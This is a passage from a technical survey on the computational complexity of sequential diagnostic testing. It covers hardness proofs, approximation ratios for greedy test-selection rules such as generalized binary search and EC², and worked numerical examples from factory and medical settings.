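Suppose there are six items, numbered 1 to 6, so the nine diseases are these six plus a, b and c. If the triples include {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, the tester runs the test for {1,2,3}, then the one for {4,5,6} if the first is negative, and finishes with single-disease tests. The total is 9 + 5 + 6 + 5 + 5 = 30, the lowest possible. Suppose instead that the triples are {1,2,3}, {3,4,5} and {1,5,6}, which contain no exact cover. After a negative result for {1,2,3}, the test for {3,4,5} splits off only 4 and 5. Disease 6 remains with a, b and c, and each test can split off at most one of these four. The total is 9 + 5 + 6 + 2 + 9 = 31, and no other tree has a lower total. An algorithm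 that always found the best tree would therefore solve every exact-cover problem.

Without the three extra diseases a, b and c, a tester could also reach a total of 16 for the last six candidates by using overlapping triples to split them into three pairs. Since no triple contains a, b or c, the tester can reach 16 only if one triple contains exactly the other three candidates.

The problem is also in NP, because a policy for perfect tests is short enough to check. The best tree has exactly one leaf per disease, as Adler and Heeringa (2005) note in *Approximating Optimal Decision Trees*. A binary tree for 50 diseases therefore has 49 branching points, so the policy names at most 49 tests even if the catalogue has thousands. Randomizing the choice of tests never helps. *A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (2025) derives this by treating the results seen so far as the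 visible state of an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has an optimal policy without randomness.

### How close a fast algorithm can come

A proof that the exact optimum is hard to find does not rule out an efficient method that comes within 1% of it. Adler and Heeringa proved in 2005 that, unless P = NP, there is some ratio above 1 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, but their argument excludes only ratios below 1.003. Gupta and colleagues cite a much stronger result, which excludes every ratio that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of diseases. Their own algorithm's ratio grows no faster than that logarithm, so only the constant factor can be improved.

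The logarithm comes from the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Suppose a patient is healthy with probability 0.9999 and 100 rare diseases share the remaining 0.0001. Every test is positive for some of the diseases and negative for a healthy patient. To confirm that the patient is healthy, the doctor must rule out all 100 diseases, so the tests must together cover the whole list. If the smallest cover has k tests, the best policy uses between about k and k + 0.01 tests on average, because the doctor almost never has to follow up a positive result. Finding a policy that uses nearly the fewest tests is therefore the same as finding a nearly smallest cover. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cover within a factor noticeably below ln n of the smallest, where n is the number of items (ln n is about 4.6 for 100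 items).

This argument works only if one hypothesis is far more probable than the others. That is common in screening, where most patients are healthy or most parts are good, but less common when a doctor already knows something is wrong and has several plausible explanations.

Machine learning has a different problem with the same name, which is to find the smallest tree that sorts a list of labelled examples into "true" and "false". Adler and Heeringa point out that this problem is much harder to approximate than the testing problem, and that earlier literature had confused the two. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm for the learning problem can guarantee a ratio of a constant times ln n, whereas a fast algorithm for the testing problem can.

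### What noise changes

When tests make errors, one disease can produce many sequences of results, and a policy may need a branch for each. Thirty different tests with two outcomes each can give about a billion combinations of results, even if there are only two hypotheses. The policy's decision tree is then too large to check in polynomial time.

A tester can avoid the large tree by choosing a fixed set of tests in advance. The plan is then short, but its expected cost may be hard to compute. Suppose the factory runs a part through 40 different scanners and then ships or scraps it. Each result multiplies the odds of a fault by a factor specific to that scanner, and the factory scraps the part if the final odds exceed a threshold. The exact probability of a wrong decision depends on which of the 2⁴⁰ combinations of results push the odds above that threshold.

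Krause and Guestrin (2014) proved in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that this kind of calculation is #P-complete. #P contains counting problems, such as finding how many settings of the variables satisfy a formula, and #P-complete problems are at least as hard as every problem in NP. The result holds even for Naive Bayes models, in which test results are independent once the hidden fact is known.

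This obstacle is less serious in practice, because a program can estimate the probability of a wrong decision to within about 0.01 by drawing 10,000 simulated parts from the model and applying the plan to each. The theorem concerns exact values, which matter only when two plans are nearly equal or when a yes-or-no question depends on a precise threshold.

Choosing the plan is harder than evaluating it. Krause and Guestrin also consider problems in which the hidden state consists of many linked variables, such as the temperatures in different parts of a building. They prove that picking the best k variables to observe is NP^PP-complete, even when the links form no loops. NP^PP contains the problems solvable by guessing a short plan and then getting an instant answer to a yes-or-no question about counting. It contains NP and lies within PSPACE. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in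 Graphical Models* (2012) cites the same result for a tester who wants to learn as much as possible about the unobserved variables. Predicting one variable from the others is easy in these models, so the difficulty is in choosing what to observe.

The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the variables form a chain, in which each depends directly only on its neighbours. The readings of a single temperature sensor over a day can have this form. Krause and Guestrin give algorithms for chains that find both the best fixed set of observations and the best adaptive plan. With several correlated sensors, the variables do not form a chain, so the guarantee no longer applies.

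None of these results gives the exact complexity of problems like the factory's, with many hypotheses, many noisy tests, a tester who adapts to the results and a hidden state that never changes. Such problems are NP-hard, since perfect tests are a special case. *Iterative Hypothesis Pruning and Distribution-based Early Labeling for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2025) also uses the decision tree problem to prove NP-hardness when the tester repeats noisy measurements until the chance of error is small. With a limited number of tests, the problem is also in PSPACE. No published result appears to settle where it lies between these limits. It might be PSPACE-complete, like general planning, or easier because the state stays fixed.

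A policy can stay small if the noise is limited. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* gives the example of a tester who knows that exactly one test result is wrong but not which one. The tester can replace each hypothesis with one copy for each possible error. With 10 hypotheses and 20 tests, this gives 200 copies. Each copy determines every test result, so a policy needs at most 200 leaves. If up to three of the 20 results may be wrong, each hypothesis needs 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,351 copies, which is still manageable. If any number may be wrong, each hypothesis needs 2²⁰ copies, or about a million.

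Computing a policy's expected value can also be hard without noise if there are too many hypotheses to list. In pooled testing, a laboratory mixes samples from several people, and a negative result clears everyone in the pool. Each person may or may not be infected, so 40 people give 2⁴⁰ hypotheses. *Dynamic Welfare-Maximizing Pooled Testing* (2026) proves that computing a policy's expected value is #P-hard if pools may contain three or more people. The proof uses overlapping pools and a policy that ignores the results, so the problem is hard even when the policy does not adapt.

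### Series systems with correlated results

The ratio rule for series systems fails when the results are correlated. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is NP-complete if the results can follow any joint distribution.

Take a machine with components A, B and C, each of which costs 1 to test. There are ten equally likely patterns of failure, and a very small chance that the machine is sound:

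| Component | Patterns in which it fails | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.6 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 | 0.5 |
| C | 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 0.5 |

The ratio rule puts A first. The tester then finds the fault with one test in six patterns, two tests in two patterns and three tests in the last two, for an average of 1.6. Testing B and then C takes one test in five patterns and two in the other five, for an average of 1.5. This order is better because B and C have no pattern in common and together cover all ten, while A overlaps with both. With many components, there are a huge number of such overlaps to consider, and no sorting rule can take account of them all.

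This is the min-sum set cover problem, in which one orders sets so that items first appear as early as possible on average. Here the items are failure patterns, and each test is the set of patterns it exposes. According to *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (Harris, Nagarajan and Tan, 2026), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 4 for this problem unless P = NP. Any min-sum set cover problem can be converted into a correlated series system with a tiny chance that nothing is wrong, so the limit applies to these systems too. Ünlüyurt lists an algorithm with a ratio of 4, which is therefore the best possible unless P = NP.

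*Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (2026) proves that selecting tests is NP-hard when the features they measure are correlated. The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks for the fewest points in a network that touch every link, and encodes the network in the table of correlations. Unless P = NP, there is also no "fully polynomial" approximation scheme, meaning an algorithm that comes within any chosen percentage of the optimum and whose running time grows only polynomially as that percentage shrinks. This result still allows an algorithm that runs in polynomial time for each fixed percentage, such as 1%, though it may slow down sharply for smaller ones. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that there is no hope of a fast, near-optimal algorithm.

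Testing a series system can also be hard when the results are independent but some tests must come before others. A mechanic, for example, may have to remove a cover before reaching the parts behind it. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is NP-complete for general ordering rules, but takes polynomial time if each test has at most one direct prerequisite. Checking whether two points in a general network are connected by testing its links one at a time is also NP-complete.

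### Testing in batches

A factory can often run several tests in one batch. In the simplest model, each batch costs β to set up, plus the prices of its tests. A larger batch spreads the setup cost over more tests, but it can waste money because the factory pays for every test in the batch, even if testing one component would have revealed the fault.

Harris and colleagues proved that finding the best batches is NP-hard even for a series system with independent components, which earlier work had left open. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5.5 found the proof after the three researchers gave it an earlier version of their paper and a prompt asking it to prove NP-hardness. They then checked the proof and rewrote it for readers.

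The starting point is the 3-Partition problem. It has 3m whole numbers, a₁ to a₃ₘ, that add up to m × b, and each lies strictly between b/4 and b/2. The question is whether one can divide them into m groups of three that each add up to b. The proof turns the numbers into a testing problem as follows:

- test i costs aᵢ and passes with probability 2^(−aᵢ);
- the setup cost is β = R − b − 3/2, where R = 3 × 2^(b−1);
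- the question is whether any division into batches has an expected cost of at most T = R × (1 − 2^(−mb)).

Multiplying the pass probabilities adds up the exponents. A batch whose numbers add up to x therefore passes with probability 2^(−x), whatever tests it contains, and costs β + x. Compare this cost with R times the probability that the batch finds a fault. The difference is

```
g(x) = β + x − R × (1 − 2^(−x))
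     = R × 2^(−x) + x − b − 3/2
```

At x = b, the term R × 2^(−x) equals 3/2, so g(b) = 0. At b − 1 the term equals 3, so g(b − 1) = 1/2, and at b + 1 it equals 3/4, so g(b + 1) = 1/4. Since g is convex, it is at least 1/4 at every whole number other than b.

The batches' chances of ending the testing with a fault always add up to 1 − 2^(−mb), the probability that at least one component has failed. Each batch costs R times its chance of finding a fault, plus g(x), and the factory pays for it only if it reaches that batch. The expected cost is therefore

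```
T + g(x₁) + P₁ × g(x₂) + P₂ × g(x₃) + ...
```

where xⱼ is the sum for batch j and Pⱼ is the probability that the first j batches all pass. The cost equals T only if every batch adds up to exactly b. Each such batch contains three tests, because every number lies between b/4 and b/2. The factory can thus reach T exactly when the 3-Partition problem has a solution.

The arithmetic holds in a small case with b = 7 and the numbers 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3, where R = 192, the setup cost is 183.5 and T is 191.988.

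| Batches, in order | Sums | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| {2, 2, 3}, {2, 2, 3} | 7, 7 | 191.988 |
| {2, 2, 3}, {2, 2}, {3} | 7, 4, 3 | 192.056 |
| {2, 3, 3}, {2, 2, 2} | 8, 6 | 192.240 |
| {2, 2, 2}, {2, 3, 3} | 6, 8 | 192.492 |
| All six tests together | 14 | 197.500 |
| Six separate tests, the 3s first | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 213.662 |

The first row costs 190.5 for the first batch and 190.5/128 = 1.488 for the second, which together equal T.

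The case with b = 13 and the numbers 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 6 has no solution, because even numbers cannot add up to 13. Here R = 12,288, the setup cost is 12,273.5 and T is just under 12,288. The best division is {4, 4, 6} followed by {4, 4, 4}, which costs 12,288.25, about 0.25 more than T.

That difference is only 0.002% of the cost, so the proof doesn't show that it is hard for a factory to find a policy within 1% of the best. For this problem, polynomial-time algorithms already existed for finding a policy within any fixed percentage of the best.

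The hardness is also weak, meaning that it depends on very large numbers. The setup cost roughly doubles each time b rises by 1, and for b = 100 it has 31 digits. The proof is still valid, because 31 digits are quick to write down and 3-Partition stays hard even when its own numbers are small. But it does not rule out an exact algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the costs themselves rather than with their number of digits. Such an algorithm might be fast enough for a factory whose costs are a few thousand euros.

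*Dynamic Welfare-Maximizing Pooled Testing* also uses a reduction from 3-Partition to prove that pooled testing is hard. Each person has a value aᵢ and is healthy with probability r^(aᵢ), so a pool with total value x has expected value x × r^x. The proof chooses r so that x × r^x is largest at the sum that 3-Partition requires, and the laboratory reaches the highest possible expected total only if every pool has that sum.

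### Tests that share machines

Batch costs can have more structure than a single setup cost. Suppose each test needs certain machines and the cost of a batch is the number of machines it switches on. Such costs are submodular, meaning that adding a test to a batch never costs more than adding it to a subset of that batch. This holds because a machine that is already on costs nothing extra.

Harris and colleagues proved that, under the exponential time hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm for series systems with submodular costs can guarantee an approximation ratio of (log n)^c for any constant c, where n is the number of tests. The hypothesis, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, holds that no algorithm solves every logical formula with three variables per clause in less than exponential time.

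In the hard cases, every test needs exactly two machines, so the machines and tests form a graph, with machines as points and tests as lines between them. Ten machines are enough for 45 tests if every pair has a test, but 45 tests that share no machines need 90. A good first batch therefore uses a small group of machines with many tests among them. Finding such a group is the densest-subgraph problem, which is hard to approximate under the same hypothesis.

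Suppose there are 10,000 tests on at most 10,000 machines, and k is the size of the smallest group of machines that supports 1,000 tests. The construction gives each test a failure probability of ln(10,000)/1,000, or about 0.0092. A batch with those 1,000 tests has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding no fault, so the remaining tests add at most one machine to the expected cost. The best policy therefore has an expected cost of at most k + 1.

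Conversely, a policy that uses few machines can be used to find a dense group. Suppose a policy uses C machines in expectation, and let batch k be the first at which its chance of having found a fault exceeds one half. The policy reaches each of the first k batches with probability at least one half, so these batches use at most 2C machines in total. They contain at least 75 tests, because fewer would not find a fault that often. Repeating the procedure on the remaining tests until the group supports all 1,000 raises the number of machines only by logarithmic factors. A good algorithm for testing would thus give a good algorithm for the densest-subgraph problem.

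The hardness depends on each test needing both of its machines. If any one of several machines can run a test, Harris and colleagues give an algorithm with a ratio of 4 + ln n, or about 8.6 for 100 tests. They also show that no fast algorithm for this version can guarantee a ratio below about ln n. When every component is almost certain to pass, the factory nearly always has to run all the tests, and choosing the fewest machines that can run them is the set cover problem again.

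## Greedy rules and how far they fall short

Testers who cannot compute the best policy usually follow a greedy rule. At each step they score every available test, run the one with the highest score and update the belief. This takes little computation even with thousands of tests. The extra testing cost compared with the best policy depends on the score and on whether some tests are useful only in combination.

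### Three ways to score a test

In the formulas below, t is a test with cost c(t), P(o) is the probability that t gives outcome o under the current belief b, and b[t,o] is the belief after that outcome.

```
information gain            ( H(b) − Σₒ P(o) H(b[t,o]) ) / c(t)
generalized binary search   ( 1 − Σₒ P(o)² ) / c(t)
value of information        ( V₀(b) − Σₒ P(o) V₀(b[t,o]) ) / c(t)
```

Information gain scores a test by the average drop in entropy per unit of cost. The entropy H(b) = −Σ b(s) log₂ b(s) measures uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the tester is certain and 1 when only two hypotheses remain and they are equally likely.

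Generalized binary search suits tests without errors. For such tests, an outcome o rules out every hypothesis that predicts a different result, and those hypotheses have total probability 1 − P(o). Each test's score is the average probability it rules out per unit of cost, so the rule favours tests that split the probability evenly.

The value of information is calculated from V₀(b), the expected loss from the best decision the tester could make immediately. A tester following this rule stops when no single test is expected to reduce that loss by more than the test costs. In the factory, this meant stopping too early.

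Suppose a device has exactly one of five faults, and three error-free tests cost 1 each. The pattern of test results comes from an example in *Comments on the proof of adaptive submodular function minimization* (Nan and Saligrama, 2017), and the probabilities are illustrative.

| Fault | Probability | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | negative | positive | negative |
| 2 | 0.2 | negative | negative | positive |
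| 3 | 0.2 | negative | positive | positive |
| 4 | 0.1 | positive | negative | positive |
| 5 | 0.1 | positive | positive | negative |

The next table gives the scores at the start. The value of information is based on a loss of 1 if the tester names the wrong fault.

| First test | Probability of a positive | Information gain | Generalized binary search | Value of information | Lowest expected cost with this start |
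|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 2.3 |

Information gain and generalized binary search both start with C. If C is negative, A separates faults 1 and 5. If C is positive, B splits the remaining probability 0.4 to 0.6 and A splits it 0.2 to 0.8, so both rules run B, and then A if B is negative. The expected cost is 2.3, the lowest possible. The scores are only a rough guide, because they rank B above A although A is the better first test. The value of information is the same for B and C.

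With two outcomes and equal prices, the first two rules always agree, since both choose the most even split. They can disagree when prices differ or a test has more than two outcomes. If C cost 1.16, generalized binary search would still start with C (0.431 against 0.42 for B), but information gain would start with B (0.881 against 0.862 for C). With three outcomes, information gain ranks a 70/15/15 split above a 50/50 one, and generalized binary search ranks them the other way.

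### Diminishing returns

Without test errors, generalized binary search cannot do very badly, and the reason is adaptive submodularity, which Golovin and Krause introduced in *Adaptive Submodularity*. Take any measure of progress f, and let Δ(t | x) be the expected increase in f from running test t after the results x. The measure is adaptive submodular if

```
Δ(t | x) ≥ Δ(t | x′)   whenever x′ contains x and further results
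```

For generalized binary search, f = 1 − P(V) + P(h), where V is the set of hypotheses that fit the results and h is the true one, so f reaches 1 when only h remains. In the example, test B removes 0.42 of the probability on average if the tester runs it first, 0.24 after a positive result from C, and nothing after a negative result from C.

The same happens in every noise-free problem. Suppose the remaining hypotheses that predict a positive result on a test have total probability p, and those that predict a negative result have q. The test removes an average of 2pq/(p + q) in probability, which grows with both p and q. Further results can only remove hypotheses, so p, q and the benefit of the test never grow.

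Tests have diminishing returns, which limits how far the greedy rule can fall behind the best policy. Suppose the remaining wrong hypotheses have total probability r, and the best policy would remove them all at an expected cost of C. Each of its tests would remove at least as much probability on average if run now as it would later, so at least one test must remove r/C or more per unit of cost. The greedy rule picks a test at least that good, so each unit of cost removes at least a fraction 1/C of the remaining probability. At this rate, reducing that probability from nearly 1 to p_min, the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis, takes a cost of about C × ln(1/p_min).

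*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* states that the cost of generalized binary search is at most ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the optimum, where p_min is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, this factor is about 7.9.

### The bound and its correction

The general theorem behind this figure covers any adaptive submodular measure that never falls as results come in. Let Q be the measure's value when testing is finished, and let η be a gap such that testing is finished whenever the value exceeds Q − η. Golovin and Krause first stated an approximation ratio of 1 + ln(Q/η). For generalized binary search, Q = 1 and η = p_min.

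Golovin and Krause's proof had a gap. The sketch above treats C as one number, but the best policy's remaining cost differs between branches, so a proof has to average it. They grouped the hypotheses by the last point at which progress was still below a given level, and assumed that the groups never overlap. Nan and Saligrama disproved this with their five hypotheses, all equally likely. A greedy tester who starts with A and gets a negative has faults 1, 2 and 3 left, with average progress of 0.68 on their scale. Test B then either identifies fault 2, for progress of 1, or leaves faults 1 and 3, for progress of 0.88. At a level of 0.92, the group for fault 2 is {1, 2, 3} and the group for faults 1 and 3 is {1, 3}, so the proof counts faults 1 and 3 twice. If the best tree takes three tests for those two faults and two for the others, the true average is 2.4 tests and the proof's sum is 3.6.

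Golovin and Krause replaced the theorem with a weaker one, which squares the factor and requires a stronger form of adaptive submodularity. Later work improved on it:

| Result | Ratio for the greedy rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Golovin and Krause, first version | 1 + ln(Q/η) | False in general |
| Golovin and Krause, revised version | (1 + ln(Q/η))² | False in general |
| *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) | About ln(nQ/η) for n tests of equal price | Stands, but grows with the number of tests |
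| Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* | 4(1 + ln(Q/η)) | Stands |

If progress comes in whole numbers, η is 1 and the last bound becomes 4(1 + ln Q).

Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, refuted both of Golovin and Krause's versions with one small example. Each of a machine's four components is independently defective with probability 0.278, and the search ends at the first positive result. Test a is positive if component 1 or 2 is defective, test b if 3 or 4 is, and test c if 1 or 3 is. Tests a, b and c cost 1 each. Test d, which could be a full teardown, costs 3.60 and always ends the search.

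The best policy runs a, then b, then d, at an expected cost of 2.50. Tests a, b and c have the same chance of a positive, so a greedy tester may start with c, and making c slightly cheaper would guarantee that choice. But c overlaps with both a and b. If c is negative, a and b each have only one unchecked component left, and the tester runs both before d. The expected cost is 2.88, or 1.15 times the optimum. A computer search by Harris and Nagarajan found a larger example with a ratio of 1.3. Here progress is 0 before a positive and 1 after it, so Q = 1 and ln Q = 0, and both of Golovin and Krause's theorems would imply that the greedy rule is optimal. The example also meets the stronger condition of the revised theorem. For Q = 1, the worst ratio is therefore between 1.3 and 4.

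The bound of 4(1 + ln(Q/η)) applies only if the tester can calculate progress from the test results alone. With m equally likely hypotheses, progress is the share of hypotheses ruled out, and the bound is 4(1 + ln(m − 1)). With unequal probabilities, the progress measure for generalized binary search includes P(h), the probability of the true hypothesis. The tester does not know which hypothesis is true and so cannot calculate this measure, which means the theorem does not apply.

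*A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* lists approximation guarantees proved elsewhere. If tests have two outcomes and the hypotheses are equally likely, choosing the test with the most even split per unit of cost has a ratio of about ln m. If all tests cost the same and the probabilities are unequal, a greedy rule has a ratio of 2 ln(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest probability. This ratio can be large even with few hypotheses. For example, it is about 41 if one of ten diseases has a probability of one in a billion.

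The same paper therefore proposes a different score, the expected number of hypotheses ruled out per unit of cost, and proves an approximation ratio of 8(1 + ln m) for any costs, probabilities and number of outcomes. For the ten diseases this ratio is about 26, no matter how rare the rarest disease is. In the five-fault example, the new score also picks C first, because C rules out 2.5 faults on average, against 2.3 for B and 2.2 for A. Another option is to keep the usual greedy rule but first round tiny probabilities up to about 1/m², which keeps ln(1/p_min) to at most about 2 ln m.

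For m equally likely hypotheses and tests of equal cost, Li, Liang and Mussmann (2019), in *A Tight Analysis of Greedy Yields Subexponential Time Approximation*, proved that the greedy rule's average cost is at most 6 × log m / log C times that of the best policy, where C is the best policy's average cost. This bound on the ratio improves as the best policy needs more tests. With a million hypotheses, it is 28 if the best policy averages 20 tests and 12 if it averages 1,000. They also constructed cases in which the ratio grows as log m / log C, so only the constant in the bound can improve.

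The rule in *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (Szyfelbein, 2026) instead scores groups of tests and picks a low-cost group that splits the candidates into small sets. For m equally likely hypotheses, its average cost is at most 7.3 log₂ m times the optimum. With 400 hypotheses this factor is 63, compared with 28 from the formula of Al-Thani and colleagues, but the rule also keeps the cost for the worst hypothesis within a factor of 3.65 log₂ m of the lowest possible.

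### When only the decision matters

The bounds above assume that the tester wants to identify the exact hypothesis. Often several hypotheses lead to the same decision and form a class, so the tester only needs to know which class contains the true one. Noisy tests also produce classes, each made up of copies of one hypothesis with different test errors.

*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* shows how badly generalized binary search can do here. Suppose a symptom has 100 equally likely causes, of which 99 are harmless and one is dangerous, and each cause has a test that is positive for that cause alone. The doctor only needs to know whether the cause is dangerous, so the best policy is to run the test for the dangerous cause and stop.

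Every test rules out the same probability on average, so generalized binary search ranks the useful test no higher than the others. If the dangerous cause is slightly less likely than the others, the rule ranks its test last. The doctor then checks the harmless causes one by one and needs about 50 tests on average. With n causes, the rule needs about n/2 times as many tests as the optimal policy, a ratio that grows much faster than log n.

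### Tests that are useless alone and decisive together

One fix is to score each test by its information about the class instead of the hypothesis. With this score, the greedy rule picks the right test immediately in the example above, but it fails when tests complement each other.

Let u and v be two fair coin tosses, and suppose the tester wants to know whether they differ (their exclusive-or). One test reveals u and another reveals v. Either test alone provides 0 bits about the answer, because after seeing one toss the tester still gives "they differ" a probability of 1/2. Both tests together provide 1 bit, which settles the question.

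Testing v gives 0 bits before u is tested and 1 bit after, so information about the class is not adaptive submodular. The argument for greedy rules therefore fails, because a useful sequence of tests may contain no test that is useful on its own. Looking two tests ahead would find this pair, but it would find no useful tests if the class depended on whether three tosses gave an odd number of heads.

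*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* turns this into a family of problems with a growing gap. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely diagnoses, each with a ten-digit binary code. Every patient also has a harmless trait, present with probability 1/2. The doctor has three kinds of test:

- one test shows whether the trait is present;
- ten tests, one per digit of the code, are positive if the digit is 1 and the trait is present, or if the digit is 0 and the trait is absent;
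- 1,024 tests each check for one diagnosis directly.

The trait test and the ten digit tests reveal the whole code, so 11 tests are enough. But none of these tests changes the probability of any diagnosis on its own, whereas a direct test provides about 0.011 bits. The greedy doctor therefore runs direct tests one after another and needs about 512 on average. The problem has n = 2,048 hypotheses, because each diagnosis comes with or without the trait, and the greedy rule uses about 47 times as many tests as the optimum. In general the factor is at least n/(4 log₂ n).

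The result covers every rule that scores a test only by the class probabilities after it, so the value of information fails in the same way. Generalized binary search does well here because each of the 11 useful tests splits the hypotheses exactly in half. Neither generalized binary search nor information gain about the class does well on every problem with classes. The next section covers EC², a greedy rule with a guarantee for both examples.

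Greedily choosing tests by their information gain about the answer is near-optimal when the test results are independent given the answer, according to *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*. If they are dependent, this rule can do arbitrarily badly, as can generalized binary search and greedily reducing the probability of a wrong answer. The coin tosses are dependent given the answer, because if u and v are known to be the same, u determines v. In the paper's medical example, a patient's test results may be independent given the illness, but they are usually dependent given the right treatment, because several illnesses can call for the same treatment.

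### Flat-rate batches

The ratio rule for series systems is greedy, and it is optimal when each test has its own cost. The batch version repeatedly runs the batch of remaining tests with the lowest ratio of cost to probability of finding a fault. Harris and colleagues show that this version can cost √n/2 times the optimum for n tests.

In one example with n tests, a batch of k tests costs k, up to a maximum of √n. With 100 tests, a laboratory might charge 1 per test up to a maximum of 10 per batch, so running all 100 together costs 10. Test 1 finds a fault with probability 1/4, test 2 with 1/8, test 3 with 1/16, and so on.

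The greedy rule compares a ratio of 1/(1/4) = 4 for test 1 with 10/0.42 ≈ 24 for the full batch, so it runs test 1 alone. If the first ten tests all pass, the chance that any fault remains is about 1 in 2,000. The ratio is then 4,096 for the next test and about 20,000 for all the remaining tests together, so the rule still picks the single test. It continues one test at a time until it finds a fault or has run all 100 tests. The machine is sound with probability 0.58, and the total cost is then 100. The expected cost is 58.5, almost six times the cost of the full batch.

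The rule's score counts only the chance of finding a fault, even though running every remaining test also settles the question when there is no fault. Harris and colleagues repair the rule with a final batch of all remaining tests, which the next section explains.

### Worst cases and measured results

A greedy rule can do far better than its guarantee. Al-Thani and colleagues ran the greedy rule on a database of 415 toxins and 79 symptoms to identify a toxin by asking about one symptom at a time. They filled in the unknown symptoms at random and removed duplicates, which left 405 toxins in one version. The greedy rule needed 8.74 questions on average, which is the minimum for 405 equally likely toxins even if any yes-or-no question could be asked.

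The theorem allows a ratio of 28 for this problem, or about 245 questions. Only 79 questions exist, so this bound is weaker than the one a tester gets by asking all of them. In harder versions with only 15 randomly chosen symptoms, the greedy rule was within 2% to 4% of the minimum. The random entries probably helped by making the symptoms split the toxins more evenly than real data would.

When tests are error-free, a greedy policy can be checked against a lower bound. With m equally likely hypotheses and two-outcome tests of equal cost, no policy averages fewer than log₂ m tests. If the greedy policy's average is within a few per cent of that bound, a better algorithm could reduce it only slightly. If the average is far above the bound, the available tests may split the hypotheses unevenly, or a different order of tests may do better.

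When test results are noisy, some common greedy rules can do worse than choosing tests at random. In 2010, *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* compared several rules for choosing tests to find out which of four economic theories best explains a person's choices between gambles. Each test offered two gambles, and simulated people answered with random errors. Over 1,000 simulations, generalized binary search and the value of information identified the right theory significantly less often than random testing did, while information gain did better than random testing.

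Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of complementary tests directly in *ReCAP*. Their system diagnoses medical images by asking an image-reading model, whose errors are persistent, about one finding at a time. They simulated eight findings, of which two were informative only as a pair, three were rare but decisive, and three were weak clues. They compared information gain with a greedy rule based on EC², which scores findings by how well they separate cases with different diagnoses.

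| Findings used | Accuracy with information gain | Accuracy with the EC²-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.621 | 0.511 |
| 2 | Between 0.70 and 0.81 | 0.799 |
| 3 to 7 | Between 0.70 and 0.81 | 0.813 to 0.836 |

Using all eight findings gave 0.838. For two to seven findings, greedy information gain achieved only 37% to 66% of the highest value any policy could reach on the same measure. The EC²-based rule reached its own optimum at every number of findings. With a single finding it was worse, because one finding of the complementary pair is useless without the other. It also lost its advantage when the researchers weakened or removed the interaction between the two findings, since it still picked one of them first.

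On real knee X-rays with ten findings, Nahiduzzaman and colleagues computed the best adaptive policy exactly. The greedy rule scored within 0.25% of it for every number of findings, although the theorem guarantees only 63% of the optimum. These scores are on the rule's own measure, not diagnostic accuracy. Across five sets of medical images, their full system used 2.0 findings on average and was right 85.8% of the time, while a system based on information gain used 4.7 and was right 83.8% of the time. The scoring rule is not the only reason for this difference, because the full system also skips findings that the image model is unsure about and afterwards drops those that did not affect the diagnosis. On the knee X-rays, dropping those findings alone cut the average from 5.4 to 2.9.

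## Algorithms with a guaranteed distance from the optimum

Most of the algorithms in this section still choose greedily, but they use a better score, a better stopping point or a larger unit of choice. Each has a proven limit on how far its cost can exceed the optimum, but the proof needs extra assumptions or gives a larger approximation ratio.

### Cutting links between classes

EC² (equivalence class edge cutting) is a greedy rule for testers who only need to know which class the true hypothesis belongs to, such as "dangerous" or "harmless". *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* introduced it in 2010. The rule works as follows:

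1. Draw a link between every two hypotheses in different classes. Hypotheses in the same class get no link, because the tester does not have to tell them apart.
2. Give each link a weight equal to the product of the two hypotheses' prior probabilities.
3. A test result cuts a link if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses. For every test, work out the average weight it would cut and divide by its cost.
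4. Run the test with the highest score and repeat until no links remain. Every hypothesis still possible then belongs to one class.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether two coin tosses differ. The four combinations are equally likely and two fall in each class, so there are four links. Testing one toss leaves one combination from each class and cuts three links. Testing the other cuts the last one. The number of links cut therefore falls from the first test to the second, whereas the information gained about the class rises. The 2010 paper proves that the weight cut is adaptive submodular in every problem of this type.

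EC² also handles the example with 100 causes, one of them dangerous. All 99 links are attached to the dangerous cause. The test for that cause cuts all 99 whatever its result. The test for a harmless cause cuts all 99 if it is positive, which has a probability of 1%, and otherwise cuts one, for an average of 1.98. EC² therefore tests for the dangerous cause first.

In the problem with 1,024 coded diagnoses and a harmless trait, the trait test and each of the ten digit tests cut 75% of the links, while a direct test for one diagnosis cuts about 0.3%. EC² finishes in 11 tests, and greedy information gain takes about 512.

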